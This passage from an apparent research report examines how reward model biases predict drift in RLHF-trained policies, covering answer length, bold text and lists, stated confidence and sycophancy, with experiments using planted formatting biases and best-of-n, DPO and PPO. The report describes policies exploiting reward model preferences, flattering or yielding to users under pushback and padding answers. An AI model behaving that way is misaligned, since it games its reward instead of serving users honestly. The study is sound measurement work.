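Centred g still depends on the answers used to measure it, as well as on the reward model. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 for every hundred tokens up to 300, and falls by 0.5 for every hundred after that. Centred g is +0.5 on answers between 100 and 300 tokens and −0.5 on answers between 300 and 500. For a policy that starts by writing 200-token answers, +0.5 predicts the early drift but no longer applies once the answers pass 300 tokens.

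Some features are also hard to separate. Lamparth and colleagues note that counts of bullet points or exclamation marks depend mechanically on length, since a very short answer has no room for many of them. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, small changes in the sample cause large changes in g.

### Counting features in the policy's answers

For the policy, the most common measure is the average number of tokens per answer. An average can hide opposite changes, such as half the answers doubling in length while the rest shrink. A limit on answer length can also hide growth. Lamparth and colleagues allowed at most 256 tokens during training, so the policy could not sample longer answers and be rewarded for them.

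A simple program can detect bold text and lists. If it records only whether an answer has a list, it misses a change from one list to five. If it counts bullet points, the count can rise just because answers got longer. Reporting both, along with the number of bullet points per hundred tokens, is safer. Reward can also rise for reasons other than length. A length-stratified comparison, which measures the gain in reward among answers of similar length, helps separate those reasons from the effect of length.

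### Stated confidence

To measure stated confidence, Lamparth and colleagues asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it give its best answer and the probability that the answer was right. They report the average probability, the share of correct answers, and two measures of how confidence relates to accuracy.

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into ten bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers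 from wrong ones.

Calibration error can rise with no change in confidence. If a policy reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80 of 100 questions right, its calibration error is 0. If it later gets 60 right with the same confidence, its calibration error is 0.2. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because the policy's confidence never varies. AUROC also stays the same if a policy raises all its probabilities while keeping their order, so it can miss a general rise in confidence. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the average confidence and the accuracy.

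None of these measures covers tone. A policy can start writing "definitely" in ordinary replies and still give the same probabilities when asked for a number. The trivia questions also differ from the training prompts, so any change in the answers to them is a side effect that the covariance formula does not predict.

### Changing an answer after pushback

Lamparth and colleagues measured sycophancy with a test from Sharma and colleagues. The policy answers a question, the user expresses doubt, and the policy answers again. The overall flip rate is the share of answers that change, and the regressive flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The overall rate counts correcting a mistake the same as giving in to the user. The regressive rate can cover different questions before and after training, because training can change which ones the policy first gets right.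 A high starting rate also leaves less room for an increase, and the model in their experiment changed 72% of its answers before any training.

Papers use the word sycophancy for different features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs it means a tone that validates the user, in Shapira and colleagues' work it means endorsing a user's mistake, and in this report it means dropping an answer under pressure. A reward model could favour the first and penalize the other two. A test that forecasts growth in sycophancy from flattering rewrites and then measures the flip rate compares two different features.

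### When the judge shares the bias

Researchers often use a language model to judge answers, and that judge may favor the same features as the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their answer pairs. These judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If a policy learned to flatter, such a judge would probably rate it as improved.

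Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if the reward model favours it and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours it, so their method can't find a bias that the reward model and the judge share. They expected the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable enough, but the sycophancy figures are a reason to check its judgments against people's on a sample of answers.

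Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judging method independent of the optimized reward. In their trivia test, the judge only decided whether an answer matched the known correct one, which leaves less room for the judge's preferences. But accuracy, calibration error and AUROC all rely on that judge, so a grading mistake would affect all three. Programs can count tokens and lists without a judge.

### A test of prediction

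In a sound test, researchers first fix the prompts and the reference policy, then sample many answers per prompt from that policy and keep some prompts out of training. Lamparth and colleagues advise using at least two reference policies of different lineages, because the same reward model can affect each differently. They also advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Automated searches for unknown biases can suggest other features to track.

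Next, the researchers record a forecast before optimizing anything, because otherwise they could try several measures afterwards and report the one that fits. They can record several competing forecasts, such as one from edited pairs and one from within-prompt covariance.

If the answers come from the reference policy, the researchers can make a third kind of forecast. They weight each sampled answer by exp(r/τ), divide by the total weight for its prompt, and recompute the average of every feature. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this is unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely writes. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then 64 weighted answers estimate an average about as precisely as 24 unweighted ones at τ = 1, and only about as precisely as one at τ = 0.5.

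Experiments should test several levels of optimization pressure, because drift can reverse direction between a weak setting and a strong one. They should also repeat training with several random seeds, because a single seed doesn't let researchers separate the effect of a reward model from random variation. Lamparth and colleagues ran four seeds for each setting and computed their uncertainty by resampling both the seeds and the answers.

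The researchers then plot each feature against the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of the number of training steps. In the knuckle example, doubling all the scores at τ = 1 roughly doubles the drift in length, which might make the reward model look twice as biased toward length, but it also raises the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.51. Plotted against KL, the original and doubled scores lie on one curve, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving τ. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need separate plots, since Gao and colleagues found that KL doesn't put them on a common scale.

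The reward model's score can keep rising while the trained model's answers get worse, so researchers need to measure answer quality separately at every level of optimization pressure, using human judgments or questions with known answers.

Finally, the researchers score the forecasts of direction by counting how many features moved as predicted, leaving out changes too small to tell from noise. Guessing gets at least four of five features right 19% of the time if the features move independently, and more often if they move together. Another baseline is to forecast that every feature will grow.

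To test a predicted ranking, researchers compare it with the observed one. In an experiment described by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. They then checked whether a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted its policy's quality, as scored by the other reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The same design works for features such as length, by testing whether a reward model's length preference predicts the growth in its policy's token count. To rank different features against each other, researchers can divide each feature's drift by its standard deviation under the reference policy.

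For size, the researchers compare the predicted and observed drift, and check that the forecast has a smaller error than simply predicting no change.

### When every reward model produces the same change

Suppose four reward models all favour long answers, and the four policies trained with them all end up writing longer ones. These matches may be weak evidence that reward model biases predict how policies change, because the answers might have become longer under almost any reward model. If policies lengthen their answers in 90% of runs with a reward model that favours length and in 80% of runs with one that doesn't, then seeing longer answers raises the odds that the reward model favours length by a factor of only 1.125. The reference policy or the training algorithm could cause the increase that occurs with both kinds of reward model.

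The reward models may not be independent either. The four in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study range from 2 to 27 billion parameters and come from two model families, but all were trained on the same collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. If all four reward models favour lists, the shared data may be the reason. The study didn't optimize a policy against any of them, so its forecasts can't be checked against outcomes.

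A more useful comparison includes reward models that disagree about length. The researchers could add one that penalizes length and was trained on different preference data, then optimize the same reference policy against it. If answers get shorter under that model and lengthen most under the models with the strongest preference for length, the measured preferences predicted the change. If answers lengthen by the same amount under every model, the cause is probably something the training runs have in common.

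## Best-of-n selection experiments

Best-of-n is the easiest way to compare several reward models on one reference policy, because the policy's weights never change. A training run adds a learning rate, a stopping point and random seeds, and any of these can affect how much a feature changes. With best-of-n, researchers can store one set of answers and score it with every reward model, so any difference between the selected answers comes from the reward models.

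### What a larger n buys

The only setting in best-of-n is n. Its KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, doesn't depend on the reward model, so two reward models tested at n = 16 both move the policy by 1.84 nats. PPO doesn't guarantee this match, because how far it moves the policy depends on the scale of the reward scores and on when training stops.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain in score | Largest possible gain at that KL |
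|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 3.02 |

(The gains are in standard deviations of the scores for one prompt, and they assume that the scores are normally distributed.)

Going from 16 to 256 samples takes sixteen times as much compute and raises the average score by about one standard deviation. The last column shows the gain from the ideal KL-penalized policy at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n achieves at least 90% of that gain in every row, so with scores like these it is a reasonable stand-in for an ideal training run at the same KL divergence.

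Best-of-n selection is a poor substitute for training when the reference policy rarely produces the feature being studied. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, so a feature found in one in a million of the reference policy's answers would appear in at most about one in 3,900 selected answers at n = 256, and a feature that the policy never produces would not appear at all.

### Planted preferences for bold text and lists

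Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran best-of-n selection with reward models they had deliberately biased. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt, and kept 71,600 answer pairs whose scores differed by more than a point. They then removed the pairs containing the formatting under study and trained a baseline reward model on the rest.

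To plant a bias, they took answers that contained bold text or a list, made a copy of each without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as better. The two versions had the same content, so the reward model could learn only a preference for formatting from these pairs. If the percentages below refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 planted pairs and 1.40% is about 1,000.

The researchers measured each reward model's bias on 200 edited pairs per feature, counting how often the formatted version scored higher. In the rows for a single percentage, the bold and list figures come from separate reward models.

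| Planted share of training data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Around a hundred planted pairs raised the win rate for lists from about even to 71.5%, and ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. The win rate for bold text took more examples to move, but then jumped. When the researchers planted both biases in equal amounts, bold tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs for the last reward model.

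These win rates make the forecast look slightly better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues made the test pairs in the same way as the planted ones. A high win rate shows that the reward model learned what the planted pairs had in common. It is weaker evidence of how the reward model will rank answers that differ in content as well as formatting, which are the kind best-of-n has to choose among.

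Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, wrote up to 256 answers to each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions, and 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Four reward models picked the best answers: the baseline, one with 1.40% bold pairs, one with 1.40% list pairs, and one with both biases. The paper's main claim is that less than 1% biased data is enough to plant a significant bias. That claim describes the win rates in the table, since all three biased reward models used for best-of-n had more than 1% biased data.

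Under the reward model with both biases, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The other three reward models also raised both shares, and the ones with planted biases typically raised them more than the baseline did. The paper plots the results for these three as curves and doesn't give their end points.

Lists became more common under the baseline reward model, even though its 51% win rate for lists on edited pairs predicted no drift. This is probably because Llama's answers with lists differ from its other answers in more than the list. They may be longer or better organized, and if the baseline reward model favours those qualities, selecting for them would also select more lists, just as confidence rose with length in the earlier example. Only the extra rise in lists under the planted reward models is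 therefore good evidence for the planted bias.

The win rates also predict the size of the change poorly. In the edited pairs, the answer with bold text won 83% of the time. If bold answers also won that often against independently written answers without bold text, and every prompt had a 42.8% chance of getting bold text, best-of-2 would raise the share of bold answers to 59%. The actual share was 51.9% after as many as 256 samples.

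The shortfall probably has two causes. Differences in content between two separately written answers usually outweigh a tiny bonus that would decide an edited pair. The chance of bold text also varies by prompt, and the 42.8% average includes prompts on which Llama nearly always or almost never uses it, so selection can't change the rate much on those prompts.

Running best-of-n on all nine reward models in the table would have been more informative and would have taken little extra work, because the answers already existed. Researchers could then have checked whether a reward model with an 88% win rate for bold produces more drift than one with 66% or 61%. With three reward models with planted biases and one baseline, the experiment supports predicting the direction of drift and roughly ranking biased reward models above unbiased ones.

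### Sorting prompts by their reward gap

The planted biases were meant to apply to every prompt. Shapira and colleagues instead asked whether a policy drifts in different directions on two groups of prompts when the reward model favours agreement on one group and correction on the other.

The prompts come from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges one the model has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers. These reward models have about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

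On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreeing answers scored higher or lower on average, and ran best-of-n with a different policy that had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet had any preference training. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, and less often where they scored lower.

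This is a fair test of direction because the gap came from answers one model was instructed to write, while the drift came from another model's ordinary answers. The forecast could have failed if the two sets of text had been too different, but it was right for both groups. Guessing would get both right one time in four.

The evidence is weaker on the size of the drift and on individual prompts. The paper plots the rise and fall without stating either in percentage points. A prompt with a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a prompt with a gap of 3, so the test can't show whether larger gaps produce larger drifts. The results are also group averages, so many individual prompts could have moved the wrong way. Splitting the positive group into tenths by gap size and plotting the drift in each would have addressed the first two problems without new sampling.

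It is also unclear what the gap measures, because the instruction to support the user probably changes an answer's tone as well as its verdict. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might prefer assertive or encouraging writing, and they did not control for length or sentiment. If agreeing answers are more encouraging even without the instruction, the gap still predicts drift but partly reflects a preference for encouragement.

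In 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts the researchers list, the template has the user suggest the correct answer. Agreeing with the user is correct in those cases, so if they count toward the 30 to 40%, the figure isn't purely a rate of preferring falsehoods. One of the three prompts the researchers sampled at random to illustrate the scores asks for the model's favourite colour, which the user can hardly be mistaken about.

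### Does training follow selection?

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies, mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy's weights to make the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other. A KL weight limits the change. For each prompt, the policy wrote five answers, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair.

Their first DPO experiment is the closest match to the best-of-n one, since it used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same four reward models. As with best-of-n, all four reward models, including the baseline, raised the rates of bold text and lists, and the one with both biases raised both rates more than the baseline did. DPO training probably also moved the policy further than best-of-n selection did, since the bold-text scale on the researchers' plots runs to 65% for DPO and to about 52% for best-of-n.

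A second experiment began from a version of Llama-3-8B that had only learned to imitate example answers and that rarely used bold text. It used the reward model with both biases. Offline DPO sampled answers for 60,000 prompts from the starting policy and trained on them all at once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, sampled each round's answers from the latest policy, and reset the reference policy each time. PPO used the same reward model with an equal number of queries.

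| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After its first round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline policy, which had trained on three times as many pairs. Training on more pairs from the same starting policy added little bias, but the later iterative rounds added a lot.

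Repeated rounds are so effective because selection compounds across them. If a policy learned to imitate best-of-5 perfectly, taking the best of five answers from it would be the same as taking the best of 25 from the original policy, and a third round would make it the best of 125. The three rounds would need 15 samples per prompt instead of 125. DPO doesn't imitate best-of-5 exactly, but repeated rounds of it compound in a similar way.

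It would have been hard to forecast the rise in bold text by applying best-of-n to this starting policy. Suppose each sampled answer had a 0.37% chance of containing bold text, whatever the prompt, and the reward model always preferred bold answers. Best-of-16 would raise the share of bold answers to 5.8%, and matching the 22.7% from PPO would take 70 samples per prompt. It would take more if the reward model sometimes preferred a plain answer. If all the bold answers came from a handful of prompts, increasing n would not produce bold answers to the other prompts, but training a network on that handful might lead it to use bold text everywhere.

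The table also shows that the ranking of features depends on how change is measured. In percentage points, offline DPO increased lists far more than bold text (17.8 against 3.8), while PPO increased bold text slightly more than lists (22.3 against 19.9). When each change is divided by the feature's standard deviation in the starting policy, bold text increased more than lists under all three algorithms and under best-of-n. Bold text also has the higher reward model win rate, 83% against 80%. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two features, and their win rates are almost equal.

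It is harder to say how much of the rise to 26.9% came from the planted pairs, because the second experiment had no run against the baseline reward model. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other teams trained from the same starting point, against reward models that had learned from more preference data. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, well above the policy trained against the planted reward model. The one trained with PPO used bold in 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. Evidently, ordinary reward models can lead to heavy formatting without planted pairs. The researchers also ran iterative DPO against reward models trained with 0.35% bold pairs or 0.70% list pairs. This is the one place where the "less than 1%" claim extends to a trained policy, but the results appear only as curves.

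The iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 judges the benchmark and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of the edited pairs, with ties counted as half. Scores on tests with checkable answers changed much less. On school mathematics problems, the iterative policy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% and PPO fell to 73.6%, while on a coding test both stayed within a point of the starting 63.4%.

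The PPO run also shows why we can't forecast the size of the drift simply by plugging the training settings into the formula for the ideal policy. The KL weight started at 0.01. At that weight, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An ideal run would have put nearly all its probability on a few top-scoring answers to each prompt. The real run made one pass over the prompts and stopped long before that, so the length of training probably limited the drift more than the KL weight did.

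### Agreement in a PPO-trained policy

Shapira and colleagues also compared the policy from their best-of-n test with a version trained with PPO. The PPO version agreed with users' mistakes more often. The researchers present this as a parallel to the best-of-n result, but the comparison is a much weaker test of the forecast.

The main text gives the PPO result for the full set of prompts. The appendix describes a more demanding plan to compare the two policies separately on prompts with a positive gap and prompts with a negative gap. This would show whether PPO follows the sign of the gap as best-of-n does, but the written results don't include the comparison. Agreement could rise over the full set if it rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap prompts, or if it rose on both. If it rose on both, the forecast would have failed on most of the prompts.

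The overall rise in agreement is compatible with a negative gap on 60 to 70% of prompts, because the size of each change depends on the starting rate of agreement. Suppose 35% of prompts have a positive gap, and the policy initially agrees in 40% of its answers to them and in 10% of its answers to the other 65%. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores exactly 1 point above every correcting answer in the first group and 1 point below in the second. Training with τ = 1 then raises agreement from 40% to 64% in the first group and lowers it from 10% to 4% in the second, so overall agreement rises from 20.5% to 25.1%.

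That would be consistent with the theory, but there are other explanations. PPO may have optimized so strongly that a few agreeing answers with very high scores outweighed a negative average gap. A policy that learned to agree with users who ask for advice might also agree with them more readily on trivia, even though the reward model favours corrections there.

The simplest explanation may be that PPO used a different reward model. The PPO version was a publicly available checkpoint, and the paper doesn't name the reward model used to train it. If that model wasn't one of the three that the researchers used to measure the gaps, it might give a gap with a different sign on a given prompt.

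Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-n and PPO but started from different policies, one with bold text in 43% of its answers and the other in under 1%. Shapira and colleagues started both from the same policy but did not establish that the reward model was the same. Only the first DPO experiment is known to share both the reward model and the starting policy with best-of-n, and the two agree on the direction of change.

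The agreement may weaken as training goes further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced more KL divergence than best-of-n, which could take a policy outside the region where best-of-n is informative. The weaker rank correlation that Wen and colleagues found under PPO also suggests that the agreement weakens, though it concerned overall quality. To test this directly for features, one could measure drift under best-of-n at several values of n, then train the same policy against the same reward model and check whether the same features grow fastest.

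## Length in reinforcement learning runs

Researchers have tracked length for longer than any other feature in reinforcement learning, because tokens are easy to count. They had reported longer answers after RLHF since at least 2020, and most attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each reward model's scores rose with length and how long the answers were after training. Comparing the two tests whether a reward model's length bias predicts answer length after training, although they did not design the study for that purpose.

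### Three settings

Each of the three settings had its own reward model. In the WebGPT setting, people had compared answers to general questions that need a paragraph or more. In the Stack setting, the prompts were technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. In the RLCD setting, a language model had written both answers to each conversational prompt, with an instruction to make one worse, for example by being unhelpful. Every run started from a version of Llama-7B, Meta's 2023 open model, that had learned to imitate example answers. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with τ = 0.04 and sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts.

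Reinforcement learning with a reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. DPO on the same preference data, with no separate reward model, also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### Splitting the reward gain by length

Reward also rose in all three settings. To find out how much of the rise came from longer answers, the researchers sorted the starting and trained policies' answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the starting policy's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences across buckets, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. The result is the length-stratified gain, the part of the reward gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared.

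Suppose 80 of 100 answers are short and 20 are long before training, and 20 are short and 80 are long after it. The average reward rises from 0 to 0.1 for short answers and from 1.0 to 1.1 for long ones. The overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. Within each length bucket the gain is only 0.1, so the length-stratified gain is 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing more long answers.

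| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Length-stratified gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with τ = 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks. Policies can be compared within a length bucket only if both wrote answers of that length, and on WebGPT and Stack their lengths barely overlapped. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL weight three times as large, which kept the policies closer together. The WebGPT share was then 15%, but the total gain was much smaller, at 0.20.

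Each bucket also mixes answers to different prompts. Before training, a 220-token answer was probably a reply to a question that needed a long one, but afterwards it could be a reply to almost any question. The level of a reward model's scores varies arbitrarily between prompts, so some of the difference within a bucket may come from a change in which prompts it contains.

"Due to length" is also imprecise, because the method attributes to length the effects of whatever tends to come with it, including thoroughness. This matters a lot for deciding whether the growth was bad, though not for forecasting drift.

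### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward models with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which scores an answer only by its token count. L is a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). They also tried a baseline that kept the longest of eight answers from the starting policy.

Twelve simulated annotators, all prompted OpenAI models, chose between each answer and the starting policy's. Each cell gives the average length and, in brackets, the win rate.

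| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 (50%) | 203 (50%) | 59 (50%) |
| PPO, learned reward model | 230 (58%) | 257 (58%) | 94 (63%) |
| PPO, length-only score | 118 (56%) | 252 (59%) | 98 (64%) |
| PPO, length-only score, no KL penalty | 167 (53%) | 248 (58%) | 163 (51%) |
| Longest of eight | 141 (48%) | 249 (57%) | 117 (52%) |

The length-only score almost matched the learned reward models on WebGPT and slightly beat them elsewhere. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while length-only PPO won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. The simulated annotators therefore weren't just favoring long answers, and PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, because padding and repetition would be improbable under the starting policy,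 so making answers more descriptive would lengthen them with a smaller penalty. If so, descriptiveness increased even though the score ignored it, much as confidence grew with length in the two-feature model.

### Does the correlation predict the growth?

For each reward model, the researchers measured the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, using eight answers per prompt. They did not compare this correlation with the growth in length, but readers can do so with simple arithmetic on the paper's token counts.

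| | Within-prompt correlation | Raters preferred the longer answer | Growth in tokens | Growth as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 55.7% | +130 | 2.3 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 63.1% | +35 | 1.6 |
| Stack | 0.55 | 59.6% | +54 | 1.3 |

The three settings rank in the same order by correlation as by ratio, but in a different order by token count, where Stack comes ahead of RLCD. A random ordering would match either the ratio ranking or the token-count ranking a third of the time, so a match is weak evidence.

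The length limits make it weaker still. Singhal and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens in their tests, and Stack answers averaged 257 after PPO (probably because the count includes a marker for the end of the answer), so practically every Stack answer reached the limit. The starting policy averaged 203 tokens, so Stack answers could not have grown by more than about 54 tokens, or a factor of 1.3, under any reward model. The researchers note that Stack answers tended to grow without bound after PPO. With a higher limit, Stack might have shown the most growth despite having the weakest correlation.

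WebGPT's test answers also came close to the length limit, averaging 230 tokens under a limit of 256. At least half of them must have been longer than 200 tokens. During PPO, its answers stopped at 156 tokens, so the reward model never scored anything as long as the average test answer. The policy had probably learned not to finish early, and the 230-token average depends partly on the test's limit.

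The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the lengths of answers to one prompt are roughly normal, the longest-of-eight baseline implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens on WebGPT and 41 on RLCD. By this estimate, PPO lengthened answers by about 4.5 standard deviations on WebGPT and 0.9 on RLCD, even though the correlations, 0.72 and 0.67, are almost the same.

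No reward model can make best-of-8 return answers longer on average than the longest of each eight, which limits the length that selection could have forecast. On WebGPT, that limit was 141 tokens, and PPO reached 230.

The preference data would have predicted the growth in length even less well. Raters favoured the longer answer least often on WebGPT, where answers grew most, and most often on RLCD, where they grew least in tokens. Singhal and colleagues examined how a 55.7% preference for longer answers in the data could become a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward in the reward model. They trained each reward model for five passes over its data and recorded how confidently it ranked each pair. Most pairs stayed near zero confidence, meaning that the reward model had learned little from them. Raters had nearly always preferred the longer answer in the pairs it ranked confidently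 and correctly, and the shorter answer in the pairs it ranked confidently and wrongly. It seems that length was the easiest pattern to learn from noisy choices, and that the reward model came to depend on it far more than the raters did.

### Changing the reward model

Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models meant to depend less on length, changing the training data in three ways. The first, balancing, removed pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. The second, augmentation, added pairs in which an answer written for the prompt was preferred to an answer to a different prompt. The third, truncation, kept only about half the pairs, chosen by how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked them.

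| Setting (starting length) | Reward model | Accuracy | Within-prompt correlation | Length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100) | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 |
| | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 |
| | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 |
| | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result |
| Stack (203) | Standard | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 |
| | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 |
| | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 |
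| | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 |
| RLCD (59) | Standard | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 |
| | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 |
| | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 |
| | Augmented | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 |

The sign of the correlation between reward and length matched the direction of the length change in all eleven runs with length data. In ten, the correlation was positive and answers got longer. In the other, which used the balanced Stack reward model, the correlation was slightly negative and answers got shorter. Always predicting longer answers would have been right in ten of the eleven, so the evidence that the correlation predicts the direction comes mostly from the balanced Stack run.

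A harmlessness reward model that the researchers trained on Anthropic preference data provides some evidence that reward model biases predict changes in length. Its scores had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. The researchers' explanation is that the harmless reply is often a short one, such as a refusal. This result is more informative than another case of lengthening would be, because the algorithm was the same, which shows that PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward model.

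The correlation does worse at ranking reward models within a setting by how long their answers will be. On WebGPT and Stack, a higher correlation always went with longer answers, though some of the differences are only one or two tokens. On RLCD the order is nearly reversed. Augmentation cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the answers grew from 94 tokens to 112. The reward model with the higher correlation produced longer answers in 10 of the 15 within-setting pairs, compared with 7.5 expected from guessing. The lengths have no error bars, so PPO noise may account for some of the reversals.

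Reward model biases are least reliable for predicting how much a trained model's answers will change in length. On WebGPT, truncation lowered the correlation between reward and length by just 0.05, and answers became 89 tokens shorter. Augmentation lowered the correlation by another 0.32, but answers became only another 2 tokens shorter.

Some of this failure is to be expected mathematically, because drift also depends on how widely lengths and rewards vary within a prompt, which a correlation doesn't measure. The augmented RLCD reward model would have had a larger covariance with length than the standard model if the augmented model's scores were more than 1.56 times as spread out within a prompt as the standard model's. The length-only score has a correlation with length close to 1 for answers below the target, yet training on it with the KL penalty added only 18 tokens on WebGPT.

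In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. For short answers, the score rose almost linearly with length. For longer answers, the curve flattened and in some cases bent slightly downward. A correlation measured on a starting policy's short answers therefore becomes inaccurate as the answers lengthen. Zhao and colleagues tested their reward models with best-of-8 and DPO because they considered PPO too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings, so they did not observe where on such a curve a reinforcement learning run would settle.

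### Holding length down during training

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO without changing the reward model. They tripled the KL weight to 0.12. They rescaled each reward by a running mean and standard deviation. They added a length term, (1 − length/N)σ, where σ is the running standard deviation of reward and N is roughly the starting policy's average length. Finally, they replaced answers more than 24 tokens longer than N with randomly chosen answers from the same batch before the update.

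| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |
| KL weight tripled | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Long answers dropped | 127 | failed | failed |

A run "failed" if its reward did not rise during training. In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the starting policy's, and reward was lower than under standard PPO.

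The effect of changing the KL weight, τ, is the easiest to compare with theory. Under weak optimization pressure, tripling τ should cut the growth in output length to about a third. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20. On RLCD, it rose slightly, from 35 to 38, and on Stack the length limit obscures the effect. One could not have predicted any of these figures from τ alone. Runs with τ above 0.12 did not converge.

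Singhal and colleagues take the failures as a sign of how much PPO relied on length. This is plausible, because if nearly all the available reward comes from longer answers and a penalty cancels it, the remaining differences in score may be too small and noisy for PPO to learn from in 200 steps. But the pattern of failures doesn't fit this explanation very well. Penalizing length and dropping long answers both failed on Stack, where more than half the reward gain was independent of length. Dropping long answers worked on WebGPT, where only 2% of the gain was. The penalty worked only on RLCD, where it was heaviest per token relative to the spread of the rewards because N was smallest.

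The result of dropping long answers on Stack may have a more mundane explanation. The threshold was about 224 tokens, and the starting policy already averaged 203 with a limit of 256, so the rule probably discarded a large part of every batch and replaced it with duplicates.

### Removing length from the reward model

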